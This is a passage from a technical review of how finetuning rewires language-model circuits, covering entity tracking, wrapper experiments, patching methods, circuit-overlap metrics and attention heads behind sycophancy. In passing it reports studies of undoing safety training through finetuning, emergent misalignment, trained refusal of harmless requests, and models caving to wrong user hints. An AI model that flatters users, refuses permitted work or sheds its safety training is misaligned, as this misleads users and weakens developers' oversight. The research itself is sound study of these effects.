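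A faithfulness of 0.89 is a share of Goat's total accuracy, most of which LLaMA-7B already had, so it doesn't measure how much of the improvement the old circuit explains. Finetuning raised accuracy by 16 points, from 66% to 82%. With only the old heads active, Goat gains 7 points over LLaMA-7B and FLoat gains 6, so the missing 11–12% of performance is more than half of what finetuning added. The researchers also left every MLP running in all these tests, so any improvement in the MLPs is credited to the old circuit.

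Prakash and colleagues then repeated the whole search in Goat and FLoat. They found the same four groups at the same token positions, but each circuit had 175 heads. These larger circuits recovered 99% and 100% of their models' performance.

| Group | Heads in LLaMA-7B | Heads in Goat (shared with LLaMA-7B) | Heads in FLoat (shared with LLaMA-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | 39 (5) | 38 (5) |
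| Position detectors | 20 | 40 (16) | 40 (15) |
| Position transmitters | 7 | 28 (6) | 29 (7) |
| Value fetchers | 40 | 68 (27) | 68 (27) |
| Total | 72 | 175 (54) | 175 (54) |

The larger circuits each lack 18 of the original circuit's 72 heads, including 13 of the 40 value fetchers, so the researchers are generous in describing them as approximate supersets of the original. Some of the growth may come from the method, because the researchers chose to start the search from 90 heads in LLaMA-7B but from 200 in Goat and FLoat.

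Some of the added heads could evidently help with the task before any finetuning. When Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's circuit in LLaMA-7B, it scored 77%, well above the complete model's 66%. They suspect that other heads, outside the circuit, interfere with the right answer in the base model. The same circuit scores 81% in Goat, only 4 points more than in LLaMA-7B, so finetuning may have helped partly by reducing this interference. But FLoat's circuit doesn't show the same pattern, scoring 69% in LLaMA-7B and 82% in FLoat.

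*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that circuit searches often have no unique answer. The result of one automated method depends on its threshold, its metric and the order in which it tests connections, and different wordings of one task can lead to different circuits. Two searches of LLaMA-7B might therefore also find some different heads. Without comparing two such searches, it is hard to say how many of the 18 missing heads are missing because of finetuning.

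The original circuit was also incomplete. With all of the circuit's value fetchers removed, the full LLaMA-7B still had 19% accuracy, while the isolated circuit had 0%. With the position transmitters removed, the full model had 23% and the circuit 2%. The full model must have other contributing heads, or backup heads that take over when the usual ones are removed. A list of heads also leaves out the connections between them, which can change while the list stays the same.

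### What the heads carry

Even if the same heads matter after finetuning, their functions may have changed. To check, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, a method from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023). A desideratum is a prediction about what the model should output if certain heads carry a certain kind of information. Each test consists of an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. If replacing some heads' outputs in the original run with those from the alternate run produces the target answer, those heads carry that information.

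Suppose that in the original prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the alternate prompt, a book is in Box A, a cup is in Box B and a computer is in Box C.

| What the heads might carry | Alternate prompt asks about | Target answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | Box B | cup | It is the alternate prompt's answer, although the original never mentions it |
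| The box label | Box Y | pot | It is in Box Y in the original prompt |
| The place in the list | Box C | cross | It is third in the original list, as the computer is in the alternate one |

Testing every combination of heads would take too long, so the method learns a number $W_i$ between 0 and 1 for each head. A value of 1 leaves the head's output alone, and 0 replaces it with the output from the alternate run. Training minimises

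$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{logit}_{\text{target}} + \lambda \sum_i (1 - W_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.01 .$$

The first term favours replacements that produce the target, and the second keeps the number of replaced heads small. Davies and colleagues report that rounding the learned values to 0 or 1 typically makes little difference. Training adjusts all the values together, so the method can find heads that have an effect only in combination, which patching one head at a time would miss.

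In LLaMA-7B, all 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters carried the place in the list. Structure readers matched none of the three descriptions and are named after their attention pattern. Patching the same heads in the finetuned models showed that their roles stayed the same, but the value fetchers produced the target object more reliably, by about 20% in Goat.

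Prakash and colleagues also repeated the mask search on the larger circuits and concluded that the added heads have exactly the same functions as the old ones. Their results support this only in part. In Goat, 56 of the 68 value fetchers carried the object, but only 18 of the 40 position detectors and 15 of the 28 position transmitters carried the place in the list. The structure readers grew most, from 5 heads to 39, but the researchers could not establish this group's function and so could not compare it across the circuits.

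"Place in the list" only approximately describes what the position transmitters carry. In tests with varied alternate prompts, patching these heads produced the predicted object at most 38% of the time. Adding random text to the start of the alternate prompt made little difference, but adding an extra box there lowered the rate to 25%. The rate was 18% when the alternate prompt said that the object was *not* in the box. The researchers speculate that the heads carry something like a running count of the box-object pairs, along with information about how each pair is related.

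### Patching from one model into the other

If the heads' roles are the same, the improvement must come from the heads performing them better, and cross-model patching can show at which step the improvement appears. For each group of heads in turn, Prakash and colleagues recorded the outputs in Goat and inserted them at the corresponding heads of LLaMA-7B on the same prompt. They then repeated this with FLoat.

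Patching the value fetchers alone raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the finetuned models. Patching the position transmitters also improved it substantially. LLaMA-7B's later layers can therefore use the finetuned heads' outputs.

The value fetchers are sufficient because they come last in the circuit and act directly on the logits. Their output therefore already reflects every earlier improvement in Goat, including more accurate information about where to attend. In the notation above, patching the output of a component with weights $W$ and input $h$ transfers $\Delta W\,h$, $W\,\Delta h$ and $\Delta W\,\Delta h$ together. The effect of the position transmitters suggests that at least some of the improvement arises before the value fetchers. Swapping only the attention patterns would help separate improvements in where the value fetchers attend from improvements in how well they copy.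 At least 29 of the 56 value fetchers patched from Goat were absent from LLaMA-7B's group.

Cross-model patching therefore shows where an improvement has arrived, which may be far from the weights that produced it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tested this difference by moving weights instead of activations. They copied the weights of one head or one MLP neuron $c$ from an instruction-tuned model into its base model and let the base model compute the activations itself. Their behaviours were formatting instructions, such as answering in capital letters or avoiding commas, for which no single next token is the right answer. They therefore measured how close the model's internal state came to a direction $v$, the average difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction. With $F$ for the similarity to $v$, the score is

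$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c \leftarrow \text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}, x) - F(M_{\text{base}}, x)}\right].$$

A score of 1 would mean that one component's weights close the whole gap between the two models.

On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, moving activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, whereas moving weights identified MLP neurons in early layers. Switching off a few of the heads ruined the tuned model's performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons did much better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons help start a signal that the heads then gather and pass on. The comparison may favour neurons, because for heads they copied only the query and output weights. (In some models several heads share keys and values, so these are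 hard to assign to a single head.) Still, the result shows a gap in the entity-tracking study, which never searched the MLPs. If arithmetic training had improved an early MLP, the value fetchers would have looked just as improved.

The improvement from finetuning sometimes lies outside the structure that researchers expected. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied parts of a finetuned model's activations into the base model. Copying the coordinates in a set of Fourier planes (parts of the activation space with a periodic structure) raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the coordinates along the 16 leading directions in which the two models' activations differed recovered 91–94% of the finetuned model's performance.

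A patched model can also behave unlike either of the two models it combines. In one experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), inserting a finetuned model's states at layer 12 moved the base model's score on a test with textbook summaries to −0.48, although the finetuned model scored only −0.04. When patching overshoots the finetuned model's score like this, at least part of the effect comes from combining the two models.

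### Wrappers around known capabilities

With ordinary language models, no one knows exactly which capabilities pretraining produced. Jain, Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) by building models whose capabilities they knew. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. They pretrained others on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that a program applies at random. These models had to perform simple tasks on the strings, such as counting a letter.

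In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model chiefly to count the letter "a", and finetuning then trained it to count "b". The researchers made some of the finetuning strings contain exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could take a shortcut by counting the "a"s as before and adding one. This gives the right answer for a string with four "a"s and five "b"s, but for one with four "a"s and two "b"s it gives five instead of two. The model now computes $g \circ f$, where $f$ is the old capability and $g$ is a small added step that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

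Whether the finetuned model used the shortcut depended on pretraining. When just 0.1% of the pretraining examples of the task involved counting "b", the finetuned model did well only on strings that preserved the relation. When more of them did, it learned to count "b" properly, as long as some of the finetuning data broke the relation.

To test whether the old capability had survived, the researchers looked for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of "a". After finetuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5–15 neurons restored this ability, and the new one declined correspondingly. Removing so few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count, so most of the old computation must have survived. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) could also still detect the number of "a"s, with accuracy rising through the layers much as it had before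 finetuning. The probe shows only that the information is present, but the pruning result also shows that the rest of the model can still turn it into an answer.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the finetuned models on the old task. Models that had plenty of practice with "b" in pretraining regained the old ability within 100–1,000 steps, while models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model, pretrained to count "b" and then trained to count "a", needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The shortcut models, which are the clearest case of a wrapper, therefore relearned the task only somewhat faster than the comparison model.

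Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained models to include plot twists on request, then finetuned them to remove this ability. One finetuning method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% in the finetuned model and 31% in the control, and after 300 steps it was 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up (75% and 81%). The finetuned model had evidently kept something from pretraining that helped it relearn twists, though its outputs no longer showed it. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could undo safety training in the same way, by finetuning a model on an apparently unrelated task.

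These experiments show that a wrapper can form, but their setup made one easy to learn because the relation between "a" and "b" let the model reuse its count of "a". When the researchers removed this relation, the compiled model still attended to "a" at the lower learning rate, but its attention changed at the higher rate. The higher rate also made the count of "a" harder to read from models that had little earlier training on counting "b". Wrappers may therefore be typical when finetuning uses a low learning rate and an existing capability is nearly good enough for the new task.

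Prakash and colleagues found that an improved ability still relies largely on heads from the base model's circuit, while Jain and colleagues found that an old ability can survive finetuning even when the model behaves differently. Neither result rules out that finetuning also adds something new elsewhere in the model.

### Other behaviours and other models

The entity-tracking study covered only one task, and its four models all descend from LLaMA-7B. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) compared 12 behaviours in three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. They patched the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through this cache. Inserting the finetuned model's cache into the base model tests whether changes in how the model processed the earlier text are enough to produce the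 behaviour. The reverse patch tests whether the finetuned model depends on those changes.

The answer varied with the kind of behaviour. Conventions, such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests, generally transferred to the base model, and the reverse patch mostly removed them. Dispositions transferred substantially. One was emergent misalignment, in which training on, say, bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The finetuned Qwen2.5 7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did so without the finetuned cache, but did so 4.8% of the time with it. Much of the shift came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as the chat template's.

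Capabilities, such as extracting records in a fixed format or converting Hungarian spelling into pronunciation, mostly did not transfer to the base model when it was given the finetuned model's cache of the text. The finetuned weights were also needed to write the answer. So for these capabilities, finetuning does more than prepare the context for the base model. This does not show that they rest on new circuits. Strengthened value fetchers would give a similar result, because they act at the last token, where the model writes its answer. Loos and Eberle used LoRA at one learning rate for their main experiments, and with higher rates or full finetuning the models seemed to rely less on the cache.

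A rougher test of compatibility is to move entire weight matrices between models. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version. They ranked the attention and MLP matrices by how much the average size of their outputs differed between the two models. They then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 from whichever model did better into the other, without further training. They tested on 50 mathematics problems, with different limits on answer length. The table gives the best result at each limit.

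| Token limit | Base | Instruction-tuned | Direction of copying | Matrices copied | Accuracy after copying | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 6% | base to tuned | 128 | 10% | 100% |
| 64 | 8% | 8% | tuned to base | 32 | 8% | no gap |
| 128 | 6% | 22% | tuned to base | 64 | 10% | 25% |
| 256 | 6% | 36% | tuned to base | 64 | 12% | 20% |
| 512 | 6% | 30% | tuned to base | 64 | 14% | 33% |

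Gemma 2 2B has 182 such matrices, so the base model kept working with about a third of them replaced. This agrees with the earlier experiment that swapped whole layers between these two models. However, the results are weak evidence that mathematical ability is located in particular matrices. With 50 problems, each is worth two percentage points. The best result at 512 tokens was seven problems solved instead of three, and the full recovery at 32 tokens amounts to two problems. Yoon and colleagues also used the same 50 problems to choose the best number of matrices.

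The ranking may also have picked the wrong matrices. Of the 64 copied, 57 belonged to attention modules, which may only have been passing on changes made in the MLPs, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. At the longer limits, copying 128 matrices worked less well than copying 64, even though copying all 182 would turn the base model almost completely into the tuned one. The two sets of weights are compatible enough to run together, but some of the changes from instruction tuning seem to work only when its other changes are present.

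## Measuring how much of a circuit was rewired

Prakash and colleagues compared circuits as lists of heads, which leave out the connections between them. Tracing every connection by hand would take too long, so newer studies use automated methods that score all the connections at once. These methods make it easy to compute how much of a circuit finetuning rewired, but the result is hard to interpret because two searches of the same model can also return different circuits.

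### Scoring the connections

Automated methods treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, one of the smallest models researchers still use. Patching them one at a time would take a separate run for each edge on each prompt.

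Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a much cheaper approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It needs pairs of prompts that differ in whatever determines the answer, such as "12 + 7 =" and "12 − 7 =". It also needs a metric $L$, such as the logit gap. The method first runs the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and records each node's output $z$. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the difference between the two outputs of $u$ is the amount by which $v$'s input would change if only this edge carried the corrupted signal. Multiplying it by the gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$'s input gives an estimate of the effect on the metric:

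$$s(u \to v) = \left|\,(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L(x_k)\right| .$$

The $x_k$ are evenly spaced blends of the two prompts' embeddings, and $m$ is often 5. Averaging helps because the gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the metric equals $e^2$, where the activation $e$ is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching changes the metric by 1, but the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, so using that gradient alone would miss the effect. Averaging the gradient $2e$ over 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gives 1.2, close to the true effect.

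The researcher then ranks the edges by score, keeps a fixed share of them (often 5%) and drops any that don't connect to the rest. To test the resulting circuit $C$, the researcher runs the clean prompt but sends corrupted activations along every other edge. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{L(C) - L(\emptyset)}{L(\text{full}) - L(\emptyset)},$$

where $\emptyset$ means that all edges are corrupted. If the logit gap is 3 in the full model, −1 with everything corrupted and 2 with the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4. It can exceed 1 if the circuit overshoots the full model.

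### Comparing two circuits

The usual measure of similarity is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Recall is the share of the base model's circuit that reappears in the finetuned model's. For a base circuit $A$ and a finetuned circuit $B$,

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}.$$

The same formulas work for nodes. If finetuning turned a 72-head circuit into a 175-head one without removing any heads, recall would be 1.0 but Jaccard overlap would be only 72/175, or 0.41. Someone who saw only the Jaccard overlap might conclude that finetuning had replaced most of the circuit. Goat's actual 175-head entity-tracking circuit kept 54 of the 72 heads, so its recall is 0.75 and its Jaccard overlap is 0.28.

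Many studies avoid this problem by keeping the same number of edges in both models' circuits. A Jaccard overlap of 0.5 then means that the circuits share two-thirds of their edges. But if the circuit grew during finetuning, each edge added to the fixed-size set displaces an old one, so the growth looks like replacement.

The measured overlap also depends on how many edges are compared. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that conflict with the models' stored knowledge. The overlap was 0.67 in Llama, Qwen and Gemma for the top 10 edges, but fell to 0.47, 0.35 and 0.40, respectively, for the top 1,000. The study therefore fixed its cut-off in advance at 50 edges, where the values were 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54.

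Overlap also gives every edge equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues used a simpler version of their method to find a circuit for indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit contained at least 90% of the nodes in a circuit researchers had mapped by hand, yet its faithfulness was 0%. Cross-faithfulness is a more direct test: it takes the edges selected in one model and measures how well they work in the other, using the second model's weights.

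### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

The entity-tracking study used a task that the base model could already do fairly well. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose harder tasks: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They finetuned Pythia 1.4B with LoRA and used EAP-IG to extract a circuit from the base model and from each of ten finetuning checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. They calculated the rate of change as the average number of nodes or edges that changed between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit.

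Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The changes became smaller as accuracy improved, and the edges that changed were mostly in the middle layers. Full finetuning gave a similar pattern, as did tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B, with the largest changes in OPT. Wang and colleagues conclude that finetuning mainly reconnects existing components rather than adding new ones.

However, the ratio partly results from the counting method. A head with 20 edges in the circuit can lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. An edge near the cut-off may also drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next, which adds two changes to the total even if the computation is the same.

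The base model got only 18.3% of answers right on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300. Its circuit can still be faithful, because faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Comparing this circuit with the finetuned model's therefore mixes a change in how the model does arithmetic with a change in whether it does arithmetic at all.

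Wang and colleagues then used the circuits to guide training. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives a higher LoRA rank (32 instead of 8) to the five layers whose edges changed most. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs for the finetuned models.

| Method | Weights trained | Add/subtract | Multiply/divide | Sequences | Common multiples | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
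| Base model | none | 18.3 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |

CircuitLoRA did better than the random-layer control on every task, so the edge changes seem to identify useful layers. But CircuitLoRA also used a different, usually higher, learning rate in those layers, which may explain part of its advantage over ordinary LoRA. Finding the layers also requires finetuning the model once beforehand. And because the result is about whole layers, it is only indirect evidence that particular connections were rewired.

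### Turning a language model into a diffusion model

A much larger change occurs when developers convert an ordinary language model into a masked diffusion model. Ordinary models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and attend only to earlier tokens. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, attending in both directions. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with the autoregressive models they came from: Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, and DiffuLLaMA 7B with LLaMA-2 7B.

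They used four tasks. Two depend mainly on the preceding text. These are indirect object identification and naming a year later than a given one. The other two involve constraints on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in the other task it must fill in a missing phrase between two passages. For each pair of models, they used 500 examples that both models got right, to avoid comparing a correct computation with a mistaken one. They kept the top 1,000 edges and calculated the average layer of the circuit, weighted by attribution score.

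| Task | Qwen to Dream: edge overlap | Average layer | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: edge overlap | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.008 means that only about 16 of the 1,000 edges are the same. Kong and colleagues conclude that the conversion preserves more of the old computation when the preceding text is enough for the task, and reorganises it when the task depends on the whole sequence. The changes in depth fit this conclusion well, since the circuits for Countdown and the missing phrase moved more than nine layers earlier in both pairs. The shift towards earlier layers held for cut-offs from 50 to 1,000 edges. However, the Qwen pair shares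 more edges on the missing-phrase task than on indirect objects, which fits the conclusion less well.

Even a low overlap can include the edges that matter most. On the indirect-object task, the first pair of models shares about 324 of its 1,000 edges. Removing these reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. This is strong evidence that the shared edges matter, though edges that rank highly in both models probably have above-average scores anyway. It's also unclear which part of the conversion caused the changes, because the objective, the training data and the way the model produces text all changed at once.

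### Moving a circuit across instruction tuning

Instruction tuning leaves the model autoregressive, so circuits might transfer more easily. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested this on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. They put 100 numerical questions, each with nine answer options, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question followed an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, which contained the anchor, either a low or a high number from the options. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. They measured the logit gap between the right option and the anchor.

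Among the top 5% of edges, the base and instruction-tuned circuits overlapped by 0.47–0.49, while the circuits for low and high anchors within one model overlapped by 0.49–0.55. Instruction tuning therefore changed the set of edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

Owusu and colleagues then tested how well each circuit worked elsewhere. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges. Random sets of the same number of edges scored about zero.

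| Model tested | Anchor | Its own edges | Its edges for the other anchor | The other version's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen base | high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen instruct | low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Qwen instruct | high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base | low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama base | high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
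| Llama instruct | low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Llama instruct | high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

In the first row (base Qwen with a low anchor), faithfulness falls from 0.917 to 0.291 when the edges come from the instruction-tuned version. Owusu and colleagues take such drops as evidence that instruction tuning changes which edges matter most.

However, the instruction-tuned model's high-anchor edges recovered 0.777 of the same low-anchor effect, so its edges can still work in the base model. Faithfulness can also fall sharply within one model, as it did from 1.066 to 0.461 in instruction-tuned Qwen. The drop from transferring edges between models also depends on the circuit being small. On a score that covers all circuit sizes, base Qwen's own edges reached 0.971, the instruction-tuned version's edges 0.910 and random edges 0.257. Overlap was almost the same in every base–instruct comparison,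 so it could not be used to predict which transfers would fail.

### Low overlap without rewiring

An overlap of 0.48 between two models is hard to interpret without knowing how much two circuits from the same model overlap. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different variants of one task within one model, again with the top 5% of edges, and found average overlaps of 0.30–0.66. Two circuits for matching entities with their attributes had an overlap of 0.46. On the prompts for one of these circuits, that circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while the other had only 39%. This looks much like the anchoring result, but here both circuits came from the same model.

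*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits even when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same distribution. A variant called CEAP was at least as stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes the instability to variation in an edge's importance from prompt to prompt, which is present even when researchers measure importance by exact patching. Averaging over a limited sample leaves some of this variation, so small differences in score can determine whether an edge passes the cut-off. Any method that averages scores and applies a cut-off should have the same problem, though the exact patching measurements covered only two tasks in GPT-2 Small.

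Redundancy is another reason. When either of two heads can perform the same function, two searches of the same model may keep different heads.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how much circuits differ between repeated searches and whether those differences affect performance. It used ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time if patching them has little effect, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, and only the frequency of the tokens in the pretraining data varied. Repeated searches within the same frequency band found circuits with average overlaps of 0.39–0.80, with the lowest value in Pythia 1.4B. Yet a circuit from one search did about as well on the data from another search as on its own, with performance ratios of 0.990–1.017.

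Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than repeat circuits from the same band, by 0.013–0.032. The gap was statistically reliable, but it didn't indicate a different mechanism, because edges found in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

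These results make the changes in the arithmetic study, which also used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that when they altered 10–90% of the prompts, the circuits were more stable than those in an untrained model. But they didn't subtract this variation from their rates of change.

The method can detect real differences. To check this, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the circuits differed in both edges and function.

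### High overlap without a shared mechanism

High overlap can be misleading too. Two random selections of 5% of the edges have an expected Jaccard overlap of only about 0.03, so almost any two real circuits will overlap more than random ones would. A stricter baseline is the overlap with the circuit for a different task.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the nodes were whole heads and MLPs, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits were similar largely because they contained the same MLPs, which made up 94% and 98% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and by another method, relevance patching,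 overlapped less, at 0.23.

A base and a finetuned model with a node overlap of 0.56 may share only general-purpose components. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons are more specific, but they vary much more between prompts. On average, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with 89% for whole components.

Overlap can also stay high when the behaviour changes. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, finetuning that reduced bias in GPT-2 Small kept 98% of the top 300 edges. The same kind of finetuning in Llama 3 kept none of the top edges for prompts about the ingroup, but 84% for prompts that combined ingroup and outgroup. An edge can keep its place in the ranking while its effect becomes stronger or weaker, and overlap doesn't measure that change.

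### Choosing a baseline

An invented example shows how baselines change the interpretation of an overlap score. Suppose the circuits that a base model and its finetuned version use for one task have an overlap of 0.48, and the baseline comparisons could give either of two sets of results.

| Comparison | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Base with finetuned model, same task | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Repeat searches of one model on new prompts | 0.50 | 0.80 |
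| Two different tasks in one model | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Random edge sets of equal size | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Case A shows hardly any sign of rewiring, because searching the same model twice gives almost as much disagreement as comparing the original model with the finetuned one. There is also little evidence that the models share a mechanism specific to this task. In case B, finetuning changed the selected edges well beyond the sampling noise, but the new circuit still has much more in common with the old one than with the circuit for another task.

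To test whether the changed edges matter, researchers need to run each model's circuit in the other model and compare the results with those from random circuits of the same size and circuits found by repeating the search on the same model. The test must keep only the selected edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, doing so raised the accuracy of a shared core from 0.12–0.62 to 0.51–0.99.

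The circuits must also be large enough to work in the model they were found in. At the sizes that ACDC chose, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2–15% accuracy in the four larger Pythia models, and they needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy. Circuits that small may fail to transfer because they were poor circuits to begin with, rather than because the model was rewired.

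## How assistant training changes the strength of existing attention heads

To measure changes in a head's strength, one has to follow the same head through successive stages of post-training, because circuit overlap does not capture them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this for a form of sycophancy in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, using two pipelines with public checkpoints for each stage: Tulu 3, which starts from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B, and OLMo 2. Both apply supervised finetuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

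### Yielding to a wrong hint

Each multiple-choice question appears with and without a cue, which is text that points to a wrong option X but gives no real evidence for it. The four main types of cue are the user saying "I think the answer is X", a fake earlier answer from the model, an irrelevant fact about X, and an earlier example that shows the same question with the wrong answer.

A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and picks X with it. The caving rate is normally the share of such switches among the questions the model gets right without the cue. Susceptibility also counts smaller shifts:

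$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{cue}) - p(X \mid \text{no cue}).$$

If a cue raises the probability of X from 0.05 to 0.30, susceptibility is 0.25, even if the model still gives the right answer.

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which a cue had made the model switch to a wrong answer, and replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the uncued prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the right answer, then patched the top eight together on further prompts. In the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this reversed 69–92% of the switches across all four cue types, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Heads chosen without data from one cue type still reversed 60–98% of the switches for that type, so the four biases rely on many of the same heads. In Qwen2.5 14B the top eight reversed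 only 44%, which suggests that more heads contribute.

The researchers call a head a reader if, from the last token, it attends most often to the letter of the cued option. They call a head a writer if it attends mostly elsewhere but patching it reverses many switches. The evidence that readers pick up the cue and writers pass it on is thin. It comes from Gemma 2 2B alone, where patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 switches, but only one when the writers could not react to the patch. Patching three random heads from the same layers had a similar effect, reversing 10 switches, but only 3 when the writers could not react.

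A reader head may also attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it. Without a cue, the reader heads in Tulu and OLMo attended most to that letter on 22–47% of the questions where the model picked it, compared with 4% of the questions the model answered correctly. Attention to the letter is therefore a poor measure of how much a head uses the hint.

### Putting the base model's weights back

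If finetuning had created the tendency to cave by changing these heads, restoring their base weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues tested this by copying the query and output weights of three readers and three writers from Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu's SFT checkpoint. On a fixed set of questions, the model picked X on 80% of cued prompts before the copy and 81–82% after it. In Gemma 2 2B, the same test changed the rate from 100% to 95–99%. Copying the key and value weights in Tulu made just as little difference.

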